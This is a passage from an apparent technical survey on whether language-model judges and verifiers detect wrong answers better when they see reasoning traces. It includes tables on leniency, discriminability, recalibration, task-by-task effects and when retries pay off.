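Asking a judge to think first doesn't reliably produce this resistance. When the six open judges wrote out their own reasoning before the verdict, seeing the model's traces raised their average rating of wrong answers by 10.4 points, compared with 13.6 when they didn't. But thinking first also made the judges more lenient when they saw no traces, so their average rating with traces was higher, at about 72 compared with 69.

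The other exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, was close to guessing without an explanation, rejecting 28.1% of the wrong answers and 22.6% of the correct ones. It improved with plain justifications, rejecting 38.5% of the wrong answers and 16.7% of the correct ones, though filler also helped it. On the questions about everyday scenes, however, justifications lowered Luna's error-detection rate from 75.0% to 70.8%.

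### Warnings, caution and solving the question first

Cai and colleagues then tested five remedies on ten of the judges, excluding the two that had resisted. Each remedy added one sentence to the prompt. The table shows the results with reasoning traces. Both c and d' are calculated from the average rates.

| Sentence added | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
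| None, and no trace | 40.2% | 22.5% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| None | 24.1% | 9.8% | −1.00 | 0.59 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.8% | 13.7% | −0.80 | 0.59 |
| Determine your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% | −0.92 | 0.60 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% | −0.95 | 0.55 |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% | −0.96 | 0.53 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% | −1.00 | 0.51 |

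None of the remedies restored the error-detection rate to its level without a trace. The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it reversed only about two fifths of the shift in c and left d' unchanged. Two small judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, accounted for two thirds of the gain. For Gemma 3-12B, the instruction raised the error-detection rate from 27.1% to 50.0% and the false-rejection rate from 7.1% to 22.6%.

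The two warnings had almost no effect on average, but the one about persuasion raised Qwen3-VL-8B's error-detection rate from 12.5% to 28.1%. Asking for a summary also helped that judge but nearly halved Gemma 3-27B's rate. Developers would have to test such a sentence on the particular judge they use.

The test of having judges solve the question first was weak because the prompt still told them to output only a verdict, which left most of them little or no room to work out an answer. Zou and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy for pairwise judging, called BIRCH. The judge first corrects the candidate answers to match the image, keeping their level of detail, and then compares the original answers with the corrected text. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

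### Hiding the answer and solving again

Verifiers can still accept wrong answers when they don't see the reasoning. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five sets of questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. The verifiers saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the reasoning. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 68% to 76% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes the same tendency in verifiers that check the actions of AI agents without seeing any text the agents wrote.

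Part of the problem is that the model was checking its own answers. Jin and colleagues had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again fixed few errors in a test by Jin and colleagues. They tried this on 1,498 answers that had been marked wrong in each of two rounds of labelling. The new answer was correct in 120 cases, or 8.0% (95% interval 6.6 to 9.6). In about 76% of the cases, the model repeated its mistake or gave an answer compatible with it.

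Comparing the two answers would catch at most about 24% of these errors, even counting cases where the second answer was wrong in a different way. This is a harsh test of solving the problem again, because the same model looked at the same image and question. A different model might repeat fewer of the mistakes.

Jin and colleagues propose a method called MirageCheck, which reviews the answers that a verifier has accepted:

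1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, which it can't see at this stage.
3. In a new context, it looks at the image and answers that question without seeing either of the original answers.
4. It decides which answer fits the observation, without knowing which one it had accepted. If it picks the other answer, it withdraws its acceptance.

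The second answer is used only to identify what needs checking. The table compares the method with simpler ones on the PMC-VQA dataset, with d' again calculated from the average rates.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% | 0.45 |
| Withdraw acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% | 0.32 |
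| Withdraw if a second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% | 0.51 |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% | 0.73 |

Unlike the instruction to be conservative, MirageCheck improved d'. It caught 60% of the wrong answers, while a stricter cut-off on the ordinary check would have caught about 49% at the same false-rejection rate. However, MirageCheck needed many model calls, averaging 9.2 per answer on two other datasets. On MedXpert-QA, where the ordinary check had done worst, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was only 51.8%, close to chance.

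In another experiment, the researchers asked five of the models to check a claim about the position of a marked region. The models gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when they had the coordinate that settled the question (such as the horizontal position for a claim about left and right), 48% without a coordinate, and 44% with the irrelevant one. This suggests that a verifier benefits from evidence that could contradict the answer, but not from true information in general. The models are also weak, since they often failed even with the relevant coordinate.

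### Resetting the cut-off

If a trace changes only the criterion, a developer can move the cut-off back. Suppose the average judge reads the traces on the image questions, and the developer adjusts its cut-off so that it again rejects 23.3% of the correct answers. It would then catch about 46% of the wrong ones, compared with 42% without the traces. The difference comes from the small rise in d', which could be chance. Recalibration restores error detection, but the developer needs a longer prompt and a set of labelled answers to do roughly as well as with the answer-only judge. If d' has fallen, as it did for all ten text judges on Natural Questions, a new cut-off can't fully make up the loss.

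Recalibration also requires a score with enough levels. A one-word verdict won't work, and even a four-point scale may be too coarse. When shown traces, the judges that Cai and colleagues tested rated about 38% of the wrong answers "definitely correct", the same top rating they gave many correct answers. No cut-off on that scale would catch those errors without rejecting every answer.

The developer has to set the new cut-off using the prompt that will be used in practice, because even adding a sentence that asks for caution can make an earlier calibration obsolete. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations meant to bias a model's verdicts reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the rates were not at an extreme, but reliably moved d' in only 3. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how models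 refuse unsafe requests.

The labelled answers should also come from the model whose answers will be checked. Fiedler measured how well one judge, Gemma 4 31B, separated correct answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, Youden's J (the error-detection rate minus the false-rejection rate) was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, it was 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A calibration based on one model's answers can therefore work for a second model in one subject but fail in another.

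Some developers use a judge only to estimate how often a model is right. They don't need a new cut-off, because they can correct the share of accepted answers instead. If D is the judge's error-detection rate and F its false-rejection rate, then

share correct = (share accepted + D − 1) / (D − F)

According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), this kind of correction can remain valid when the share of correct answers changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same. Adding explanations changes those rates. In the image experiment, 46.7% of the answers were correct, but the average judge would accept 79% of all the answers after reading the traces. Correcting the 79% with error rates measured without traces gives an estimate that 114% of the answers were correct, which is impossible. Using the rates measured with traces gives the right share, but doesn't show which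 accepted answers are wrong.

A single adjustment works best if the explanations affect all answers about equally. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for cases where they don't. It uses a representation of each comparison to find groups in which the judge makes systematic errors, then corrects each group separately. The method reduced bias and improved accuracy on five benchmarks. So far it applies only to choices between two responses, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups because their errors are hard to estimate from few labels.

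## Which tasks gain from reading the reasoning

Reading the trace helps a verifier catch a wrong answer only if the trace contains a sign of the error that the verifier wouldn't find in the answer. How often that happens depends on the task. In a mathematics problem, the mistake is usually in one of the written steps. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points and gets four, anyone can find the mistake by counting the bullets in the output. If a model misremembers a date, the trace may state the wrong date with no sign that it is wrong. The solution about Cindy's books is wrong because it leaves something out.

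### Errors in the written steps

Wang, Long and colleagues made the widest comparison across tasks in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of how to train one model for several domains. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 14 million examples and had it judge its own answers to competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA Diamond), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword (IFEval). The model judged its answers once from the final answer and once from the reasoning, and could think before both verdicts.

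| Task | Answers correct | Best constant verdict | Score from the final answer | Score from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0% | 56.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.9% | 55.9 | 84.4 | 95.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.7% | 57.3 | 48.3 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 79.5% | 79.5 | 81.6 | 72.3 |

The paper doesn't define its "judge score" beyond stating that it depends on the correct answers. It is probably plain accuracy, because 16 of the 18 published AIME scores correspond to a whole number of correct verdicts out of 240, which would be eight answers to each of the 30 problems. The "best constant verdict" column gives the accuracy of accepting every answer or rejecting every answer, whichever is higher.

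On this interpretation, the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics. Only 56% of the AIME answers were correct, so leniency alone can't produce a score of 91.8. The model must have caught at least 81% of the wrong answers and accepted at least 85% of the correct ones. The 25-point gain on GPQA is larger, but the baseline was only 48.3. Rejecting every answer would have scored higher, and guessing could have matched that baseline.

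These gains are hard to compare with others because both prompts included an instruction not to solve the problem. That instruction handicaps a judge that sees only the answer much more than one that can read a worked solution. When Zhu and colleagues let judges think freely about 40 MATH-500 answers, reading the reasoning added only about 6 points.

The judge that read the reasoning didn't see the final answer. It had to say whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer. The experiment therefore replaces the answer with the reasoning instead of showing both. This probably matters little in mathematics, because the reasoning normally arrives at the answer anyway.

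### How later training changed the gain

The researchers then trained six copies of the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, five on a different domain each and the sixth on all five domains. Each model again judged its own answers. The table gives the score from the reasoning minus the score from the final answer.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
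|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.9 | +11.3 | +25.1 | −9.3 |
| Mathematics | +12.6 | +6.5 | −4.7 | −13.6 |
| Coding | +7.1 | +6.7 | +16.3 | −15.5 |
| Science | +19.1 | +6.2 | +19.4 | −13.6 |
| Instruction following | +6.6 | +9.2 | +16.3 | −25.8 |
| Tool use | +18.6 | +7.8 | +26.0 | +3.4 |
| All five at once | −0.5 | +3.8 | −13.3 | −53.0 |

Reading the reasoning helped on programming problems after every kind of training, and it helped on AIME in every model except the one trained on everything at once. In two more models, which combined the five specialists, it helped and hurt on the same tasks as in the original fine-tuned model.

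On GPQA, training in mathematics turned a large gain from reading the reasoning into a small loss. But the mathematics model got 58.5% of the questions right, so accepting every answer would have scored 58.5, and its two judging scores, 60.9 and 56.2, were both close to that. The model trained on all five domains scored 42.6 when judging from the reasoning, lower than it would have scored by accepting everything (53.6) or rejecting everything (46.4). It must therefore have accepted a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones.

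It's hard to say why the gains changed, because the training changed both the judge and the answers it judged. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Having all the models judge the same set of answers would separate the two effects.

Wang, Long and colleagues report that models that solved more problems were better at judging from final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging from the reasoning (−0.53). They conclude that training for correct answers can weaken a model's ability to check reasoning. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with nine models requires about 0.67 in either direction. The positive correlation could also reflect the higher share of correct answers, which favours a lenient judge. The negative one depends heavily on the model trained on everything at once; without it, the published averages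 give about −0.35.

Errors in the steps help a verifier only if they tend to accompany wrong answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on synthetic grade-school problems for which a program could check every step. On problems like those in training, the models' answers were correct about as often as their traces were valid, but the two rates diverged as the problems required more steps. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, although they never wrote a valid trace. A perfect checker of steps would have rejected all of those correct answers. Ordinary models don't learn from swapped traces, but the experiment shows that most answers can be correct even when every trace is invalid.

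### Errors in the output

IFEval is the one task in the comparison where judging from the reasoning usually did worse. Wang, Long and colleagues attribute this to an "intent-execution gap". The reasoning may contain a sensible plan, such as "I will output exactly three bullet points", while the output has four, so a judge that reads only the plan will approve the faulty output.

Gaps between plan and output surely happen, but they can't explain most of the low scores. Such gaps would make the judge accept too much, and a judge that accepted every output from the fine-tuned model would still score 79.5. To score 72.3, the judge must have rejected at least 9% of the outputs that followed the instructions. The model trained on everything at once followed the instructions 93.5% of the time, so its score of 27.5 means the judge rejected at least 71% of its correct outputs.

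Many of the rejections may simply be the result of the judge's prompt, which told it to choose "insufficient" if it could not determine correctness. The judge could not count the bullet points in a response it hadn't seen. The researchers also counted a verdict as a rejection if their software couldn't read it.

The experiment therefore shows that reasoning is a poor substitute for the output, but it doesn't show that a verifier does worse when it sees both. A verifier might do worse with both if reading the plan makes it less likely to count. Even here, the model trained on tool use did slightly better from the reasoning, scoring 88.5 compared with 85.1 from the output. Wang, Long and colleagues suggest that working with tools taught it to monitor its own steps, but only one of the nine models had this training alone, and the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

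A developer often doesn't need a language model to check whether an answer follows instructions like these. A short program can count words or check that a file is valid JSON, and the researchers got their IFEval labels this way. A model is more useful for instructions about tone or content, which IFEval does not cover.

In coding tasks, the program is the output but also contains the steps, so a verifier that doesn't see the reasoning can still look for the faulty line. But all nine models judged their programs better when they read the reasoning, by 4 to 11 points. When tests are available, running the program against them would be stronger evidence than either method.

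### Facts that the trace only asserts

*CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly chooses "swallow" in a school science question, but its reasoning includes the false claim that bats lay eggs. Nothing else in the reasoning contradicts this claim. A verifier would need knowledge of bats to spot the error, and one with enough knowledge of biology could probably have answered the question without reading the reasoning.

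Xiong and colleagues tested how much the wording of a trace reveals about the answer. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on surface features of the language in each trace to predict whether the answer was correct. Each test had 500 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for three open models before any further training.

| Answering model | Mathematics (MathQA) | Medicine (MedQA) | School science (OpenBookQA) |
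|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.560 |

The classifier found a clear signal in mathematics and almost none in medicine. Xiong and colleagues also trained the models to be confident only when their reasoning supported the answer. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's figure in mathematics to 0.741, but the figures for medicine stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that correctness in medicine and science depends more on knowledge that the wording doesn't reveal.

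The classifier doesn't understand the text, so a verifier with medical knowledge might find errors it missed. The experiment also has no answer-only arm. The mathematics signal could partly reflect question difficulty, if models write differently on problems that are hard for them. But the pattern fits Tu and colleagues' results on factual questions, where the traces didn't help any of the ten judges separate right answers from wrong ones.

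Other results are more favourable to reading the reasoning. The verifiers that Xiao and colleagues trained on general-knowledge questions gained 3 to 5 points from seeing the whole response, and most of the nine models made large gains on GPQA. However, GPQA may not test knowledge in the same sense. Training in mathematics improved the fine-tuned model's GPQA answers more than training in science did, which Wang, Long and colleagues take as a sign that the questions depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific facts. If so, many of the errors would again be in the written steps.

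### Questions that come with documents

When the answering model works from documents, a verifier can check the answer against the same documents. Reading the reasoning might help the verifier find the relevant passage, but it has the evidence even without the reasoning.

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested this with 400 questions that require combining several facts, 200 from the MuSiQue dataset, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. A DeepSeek model generated an answer and a rationale, meaning a short account of its reasoning. The same model, used as a verifier, then received the documents and the answer and classified the answer as supported by the documents or not. The researchers varied only the rationale, which they left out, paraphrased, changed by replacing a key name or date with a wrong one, or altered to imply a different answer. The table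 shows the percentage of answers that the verifier accepted as supported.

| Rationale | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| Original | 85.5 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Paraphrased | 84.5 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Name or date swapped | 46.5 | 66.0 | 42.0 |
| Implies another answer | 45.0 | 65.0 | 48.0 |

The original rationale changed the acceptance rate by at most 3 points and the accuracy of the verifier's final answers by at most 1 point. However, on MuSiQue, 14% of individual verdicts differed with and without the rationale, compared with 4% between the original rationale and a paraphrase of it. The changes almost cancelled out because 15 acceptances became rejections and 13 rejections became acceptances. The published results don't show whether the new verdicts were better.

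They do show that the verifier was very lenient with or without the rationale. On HotpotQA, it accepted all 100 answers when it saw the original rationale, although only 68 matched the reference exactly. Exact matching is too strict, and when Zhang and Wu audited 100 examples, they attributed 16 apparent failures to the metric. But a verifier that accepts every answer doesn't catch any wrong ones, so there was little chance of finding a gain on this dataset.

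The altered rationales had a much larger effect, changing 34% to 55% of the verdicts relative to the original rationale, even though the documents and the answer were the same. The researchers had asked the verifier to consider whether the rationale was faithful to the documents. When they removed that request, the altered rationales still changed 10% to 22% of the verdicts, while paraphrases changed at most 2.5%.

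If the verifier is meant to catch wrong answers, some of these changes are false rejections. On HotpotQA, it stopped supporting 24 correct answers after the name swaps and 19 after the conflicting rationales.

Asking the verifier separate questions helped. Zhang and Wu asked it whether the answer was supported, whether the rationale was faithful, and whether the whole output was acceptable. With swapped names, it rated the answer as supported in 90% of cases and the rationale as faithful in 12%. Its overall verdict was also favourable in 12%, so that verdict depended almost entirely on the rationale. Asking separately about the answer recovered 16 of the 24 correct answers and 10 of the 19.

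The verifier also missed the planted errors in 16 of the 42 altered rationales that passed a human check. A DeepSeek reasoning model in the same role largely ignored the rationale.

In ordinary use, a verifier would meet fewer such errors. Zhang and Wu audited 100 unaltered examples and found that 11 had rationales that were unfaithful to the documents. Some of those 11 would still have correct answers. The results with corrupted rationales show that the verifier reads the text, but the experiment doesn't measure how many wrong answers the verifier would catch by reading it.

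### Agents that use tools

The trace of a tool-using agent also contains the tools' output, which was probably the main reason the R2E-Gym verifiers chose better patches when they read the whole session.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used judges with and without the tool trace on a simpler task. Three open models had to find where a function or class is defined in one of 16 Python projects, and they could list folders and open files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 1,917 runs, with five verdicts on each. It checked whether the answer was correct when given only the question and answer, and whether the tool trace supported every factual claim in the answer when given the trace as well.

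The judges answered different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the gain from reading the trace, though each result is still informative. The next table gives error rates for the answer-only judge, calculated from its published agreement with the labels and its precision. The precision must refer to the answers the judge called correct, because the figures for the smallest model would otherwise be impossible.

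| Answering model | Answers correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 95% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.8% | 93% | 77% |

Without the trace, the judge rejected most correct answers and couldn't distinguish Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers from its wrong ones. Its verdicts were right 62.8% of the time across the three models, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The judge had to remember where each function was, and many of the projects were obscure. Opening the right file should help a great deal in cases like this.

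The judge that saw the trace rated only 6.4% of the answers as fully supported, although about 37% were correct. As a test of correctness, it would have rejected more than 80% of the correct answers. The agents often saw the right path in a list of folders or recalled it, then gave it as their answer without opening the file.

Elkoussy and Perez also used a fixed rule, which requires every file, function and identifier named in the answer to appear in a file that the agent opened. Under the default prompt, about 6% of the answers that passed this rule were correct, compared with 43% of those that failed it, so rejecting the answers that failed would have lowered accuracy among the accepted ones. This is partly because the weakest model opened the most files, but the pattern also held within that model's answers, where 7% of those that passed were correct, compared with 16% of those that failed.

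Two runs illustrate the difficulty. In one, an agent was asked about a function in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three folders and named a file it had never opened. The function was elsewhere, and a verifier reading the trace could see that the agent had guessed. In the other, an agent working on a project called ocpp opened a file containing a class with the right name and gave that file as its answer. The reference answer was a different file with a class of the same name. The trace looks like good evidence for the agent's answer, and it's debatable whether that answer was wrong.

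Reading the trace is unavoidable when the procedure itself matters. Elkoussy and Perez mention a medical agent that skips a required check for dangerous drug interactions or conditions. Its recommendation may be right, and no verifier could discover the omission from the recommendation alone. Their framework scores a trace by the rules it satisfies, weighted by importance:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

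The compliance score can be computed without a language model, but someone has to write the rules. Breaking a rule is only moderate evidence of a wrong answer. On artificial workflows, where the agents called simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order, compliance and correct answers correlated at 0.60 across 84 combinations of model and task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right with an average compliance of only 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B got 43% right with an average compliance of 0.87.

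A test of trace-reading judges should also include sessions without faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs faulty agent sessions with clean ones, because otherwise a judge that flags every session can appear to detect every kind of fault.

### Something left out

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues compared three kinds of fault in reasoning about moral questions. Each question combined an image with a short text, and a model explained whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers took explanations with no apparent faults and removed a necessary premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

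In one study, 800 people each read one explanation and judged whether it contained an error. They noticed 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the invented details and 39% of the omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Six vision-language models also had the most difficulty with omissions. Depending on the model, they detected 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the invented details and 30–68% of the omissions.

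Park and colleagues then repeated the check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The checks caught contradictions in 100% of calls, invented details in 95.6% and omissions in 28.4%. They tended to miss the same omissions each time, although the researchers describe the detection of omissions as unstable. If every omission had a 28.4% chance of detection in each call, five calls would find about 81% of them at least once, but they found only 42%. Running the same check more often would therefore probably not help much.

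Changing the question helped more. The table gives the results for three prompts, with d' calculated from the published rates.

| The prompt asks about | Omissions detected | Sound explanations flagged | Discriminability (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in general | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| A list of error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Omissions in particular | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The list of error types caught far more omissions without raising any extra false alarms. Park and colleagues conclude that targeted prompts catch more omissions but also raise more false alarms, which is true of the last prompt but not of the list. The list may have worked simply because it included missing premises as something to look for. A model asked a general question about errors focuses on what is written, so it can miss what was left out.

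In a word problem like the one about Cindy's books, the question lists what a solution must include. For moral questions, it's less clear what a complete explanation must include, and some of the removed premises may have seemed too obvious to mention.

These experiments measure the detection of faulty reasoning, not of wrong answers. The researchers deliberately paired the explanations with both correct and incorrect verdicts. Omissions still matter for detecting both. When GPT-5.2 labelled unaltered explanations from the same six models, omissions were the most common fault it found.

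### The comparison by task

The next table lists the results from this section and earlier ones. Their sizes aren't directly comparable because the verifiers, measures and shares of correct answers differ.

| Task | Effect of reading the reasoning | Size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Usually a gain | +19 points for the fine-tuned 4B model; −0.5 to +19 after further training | Moderate. Nine related models judged their own work, and the prompt forbade solving the problem |
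| MATH-500 problems, other judges | Depends on whether the judge can think first | −2 to −24 points without thinking, +6 with it | Weak. The tests had 140 and 40 answers |
| Programming problems | Gain | +4 to +11 points | Moderate. All nine models gained, but under the same prompt |
| Software repair by agents | Gain | +5 points in problems solved | Moderate. Separately trained verifiers, but one set of problems |
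| Graduate-level science | Usually a gain | +25 points for the fine-tuned model; −13 to +26 after further training | Weak. The answer-only baseline was close to guessing |
| General-knowledge multiple choice | Gain | +3 to +5 points | Fairly strong for trained verifiers that can't think first |
| Short factual questions | No sign of better discriminability | Accuracy fell by up to 27 points or rose by up to 13 | Fairly strong for judges that reply at once |
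| Medicine | Unknown | Wording alone gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.59 | Weak. No answer-only arm |
| Questions with documents | Little change in acceptance | At most 3 points | Weak. No error-detection rates |
| Questions about images | More acceptances, with little change in discriminability | Error detection fell by 14 points | Fairly strong. 14 judges, matched answers and control texts |
| Instruction following | Reasoning usually can't replace the output | −9 points for the fine-tuned model; −53 to +3 after further training | Weak. The judge never saw the output and the reasoning together |
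| Finding code with tools | Unknown | No matched comparison | None. The two judges answered different questions |

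## Deciding what to show the verifier and how to use its verdict

Developers mainly use a verifier's verdict to accept or reject an answer, decide whether to try again, choose among several answers, or pick out answers for a person to check. A verifier that suits one use can be a poor choice for another, so it makes sense to choose the use before deciding whether to show the verifier the trace.

| Use of the verdict | What to measure |
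|---|---|
| Accept or reject an answer | Error-detection and false-rejection rates, weighted by the cost of each mistake |
| Retry rejected answers | Wrong answers repaired minus correct answers damaged |
| Choose among several answers to a question | Accuracy of the chosen answers, compared with majority voting |
| Send doubtful answers to a person | Errors found among the answers that people have time to check |

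### Rejecting answers and sending them to a person

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the trace-reading verifier accepts 40 more correct answers and 30 more wrong answers than the answer-only verifier. It is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer is less than 40/30, or about 1.3, times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

Rejecting an answer also has to lead to a better outcome, which can simply be giving no answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) applied a verifier to single attempts by the R2E-Gym software agent. Rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The share of solved problems counts a withheld patch the same as a wrong one, so it doesn't suit a developer who would rather have no patch than a bad one.

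If people check the rejected answers, their time is usually the limit, so the ranking of the answers matters more than the yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose they can check 130 of the 1,000 answers. The trace-reading verifier rejects 130, and 90 of those are wrong. A random 130 of the answer-only verifier's 200 rejections would contain only 78 errors. But if that verifier gives scores, its 130 most suspicious answers would contain about 91 errors, because the two verifiers have almost the same discriminability (d').

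### When a retry pays

A second attempt can repair a wrong answer or damage a correct one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a rule for when the repairs outweigh the damage. Suppose a verifier rejects N answers with a precision of π (the share of them that are wrong). The retry turns a share R of the rejected wrong answers into correct ones, and a share D of the rejected correct answers into wrong ones. (D is the damage rate here, not the error-detection rate.) If the retry always replaces the first answer, the number of correct answers changes by

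N [πR − (1 − π)D]

This is positive only if

π > D / (R + D)

If R is 0.30 and D is 0.10 in the 1,000-answer example, the threshold is 0.10/0.40, or 25%, and both verifiers are well above it.

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 200 | 130 |
| Precision | 60% | 69% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 36 | 27 |
| Correct answers damaged | 8 | 4 |
| Net gain | 28 | 23 |

The trace-reading verifier is more precise but worth less here because it rejects fewer answers. The answer-only verifier rejects 70 more, of which 30 (43%) are wrong. That share is still above the threshold, so the extra retries add five correct answers. Retrying all 1,000 answers would lose 20 correct answers overall, because only 20% of the 1,000 are wrong. If retries are expensive, the trace-reading verifier may still be the better choice, because it gains 0.18 correct answers per retry, compared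 with 0.14 for the answer-only verifier.

Most of the difference disappears if the developer can move the cut-offs. The best cut-off is where the next answer to be rejected has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the bell-curve assumption behind d' holds, each verifier would then have a net gain of 29 to 30 answers.

The rule also explains why retrying from scratch often helps little. If the retry ignores the first answer and is correct with probability s on the rejected questions, R is s and D is 1 − s. The threshold is then 1 − s, so retrying improves accuracy only if the new answers are correct more often than the ones they replace.

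In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) analyzes the case in which a model revises every answer, so the precision is the share of answers that are wrong. At 75% accuracy, R has to be more than 3 times D, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times D. Reitich applies this to a published test in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. Only nine of the original answers were wrong, so the review had far more correct answers to damage than wrong ones to repair.

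### Testing a trace by changing the question

Hegde measured R and D with Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023 that answered 27.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly. A detector checked each trace for false equations, unused numbers and similar faults. It rejected 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong (D = 74.6%). At those rates the precision threshold is 85.9%, which the detector barely exceeded. The net gain was eight correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

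The detector missed many errors because 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. As in the problem about Cindy's books, the model had carried out the wrong plan correctly. Hegde therefore added a test that compares the trace with the model's behaviour on a slightly different question:

1. A program turns the trace into a formula that uses the numbers in the question.
2. It changes one of those numbers and calculates the answer that the formula predicts.
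3. The model answers the changed question.
4. If the model's answer matches the prediction, the test supports the trace. If not, the test counts against it.

In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, multiplied the result by the $2 price and answered 82. All of its equations are true, and the detector accepted the answer. With the price raised to $5, its formula gives 205, but the model answered 450, and this mismatch counted against the trace in the test.

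Hegde could apply the test to 847 first answers, of which 31.6% were correct. Of the 241 that passed, 60.6% were correct. A failed test was much weaker evidence, since 45.5% of the correct traces also failed. This happened partly because the model often got the changed question wrong, as it did with the eggs, where the correct answer was 45. A wrong trace can also pass if the model repeats its faulty method.

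Using this test to choose between the first answer and the retry raised the number of correct answers from 367 to 382, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). The test decided the choice for only 90 questions. Hegde blames the low repair rate. At most 16% of the wrong traces started correctly before going wrong, so a retry usually had no correct reasoning to build on and became a new attempt at a question the model had just failed. With the same number of retries and the same R, even a perfect detector would add only about 66 correct answers, or five percentage points.

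Hegde concludes that "Repair, not detection, is the open problem." That seems somewhat too strong, because 66 answers is still eight times the actual gain, and doubling the repair rate would gain about the same. Hegde never used a failed test as a reason to retry, because too many correct answers failed. In one version, a passed test cancelled the retry, but this protected only 3 of the 67 correct answers that the detector rejected. The experiment shows that a better detector helps little when retries rarely work, but the rates it measured may not apply to stronger models.

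### The repair rate depends on what the retry adds

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bottleneck, with errors harder to find than to repair. Their verifier checked the chemical facts in a model's answer against databases. When it found an error, it gave the model the correct value and asked again. Depending on the type of fact, the verifier found only 19–94% of errors, but 80–97% of those it found were repaired. For molecular formulas, it found 82% of errors and repaired 97% of those, which lowered the error rate from 22% to 4%.

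When Polat and colleagues had the model retry its formation energies without giving it the correct values, detecting more errors did not improve accuracy. Adding a check for disagreement between repeated samples raised the share of errors found from 19% to about 94%, but the check also rejected many correct values, and the model often replaced a wrong value with another wrong one.

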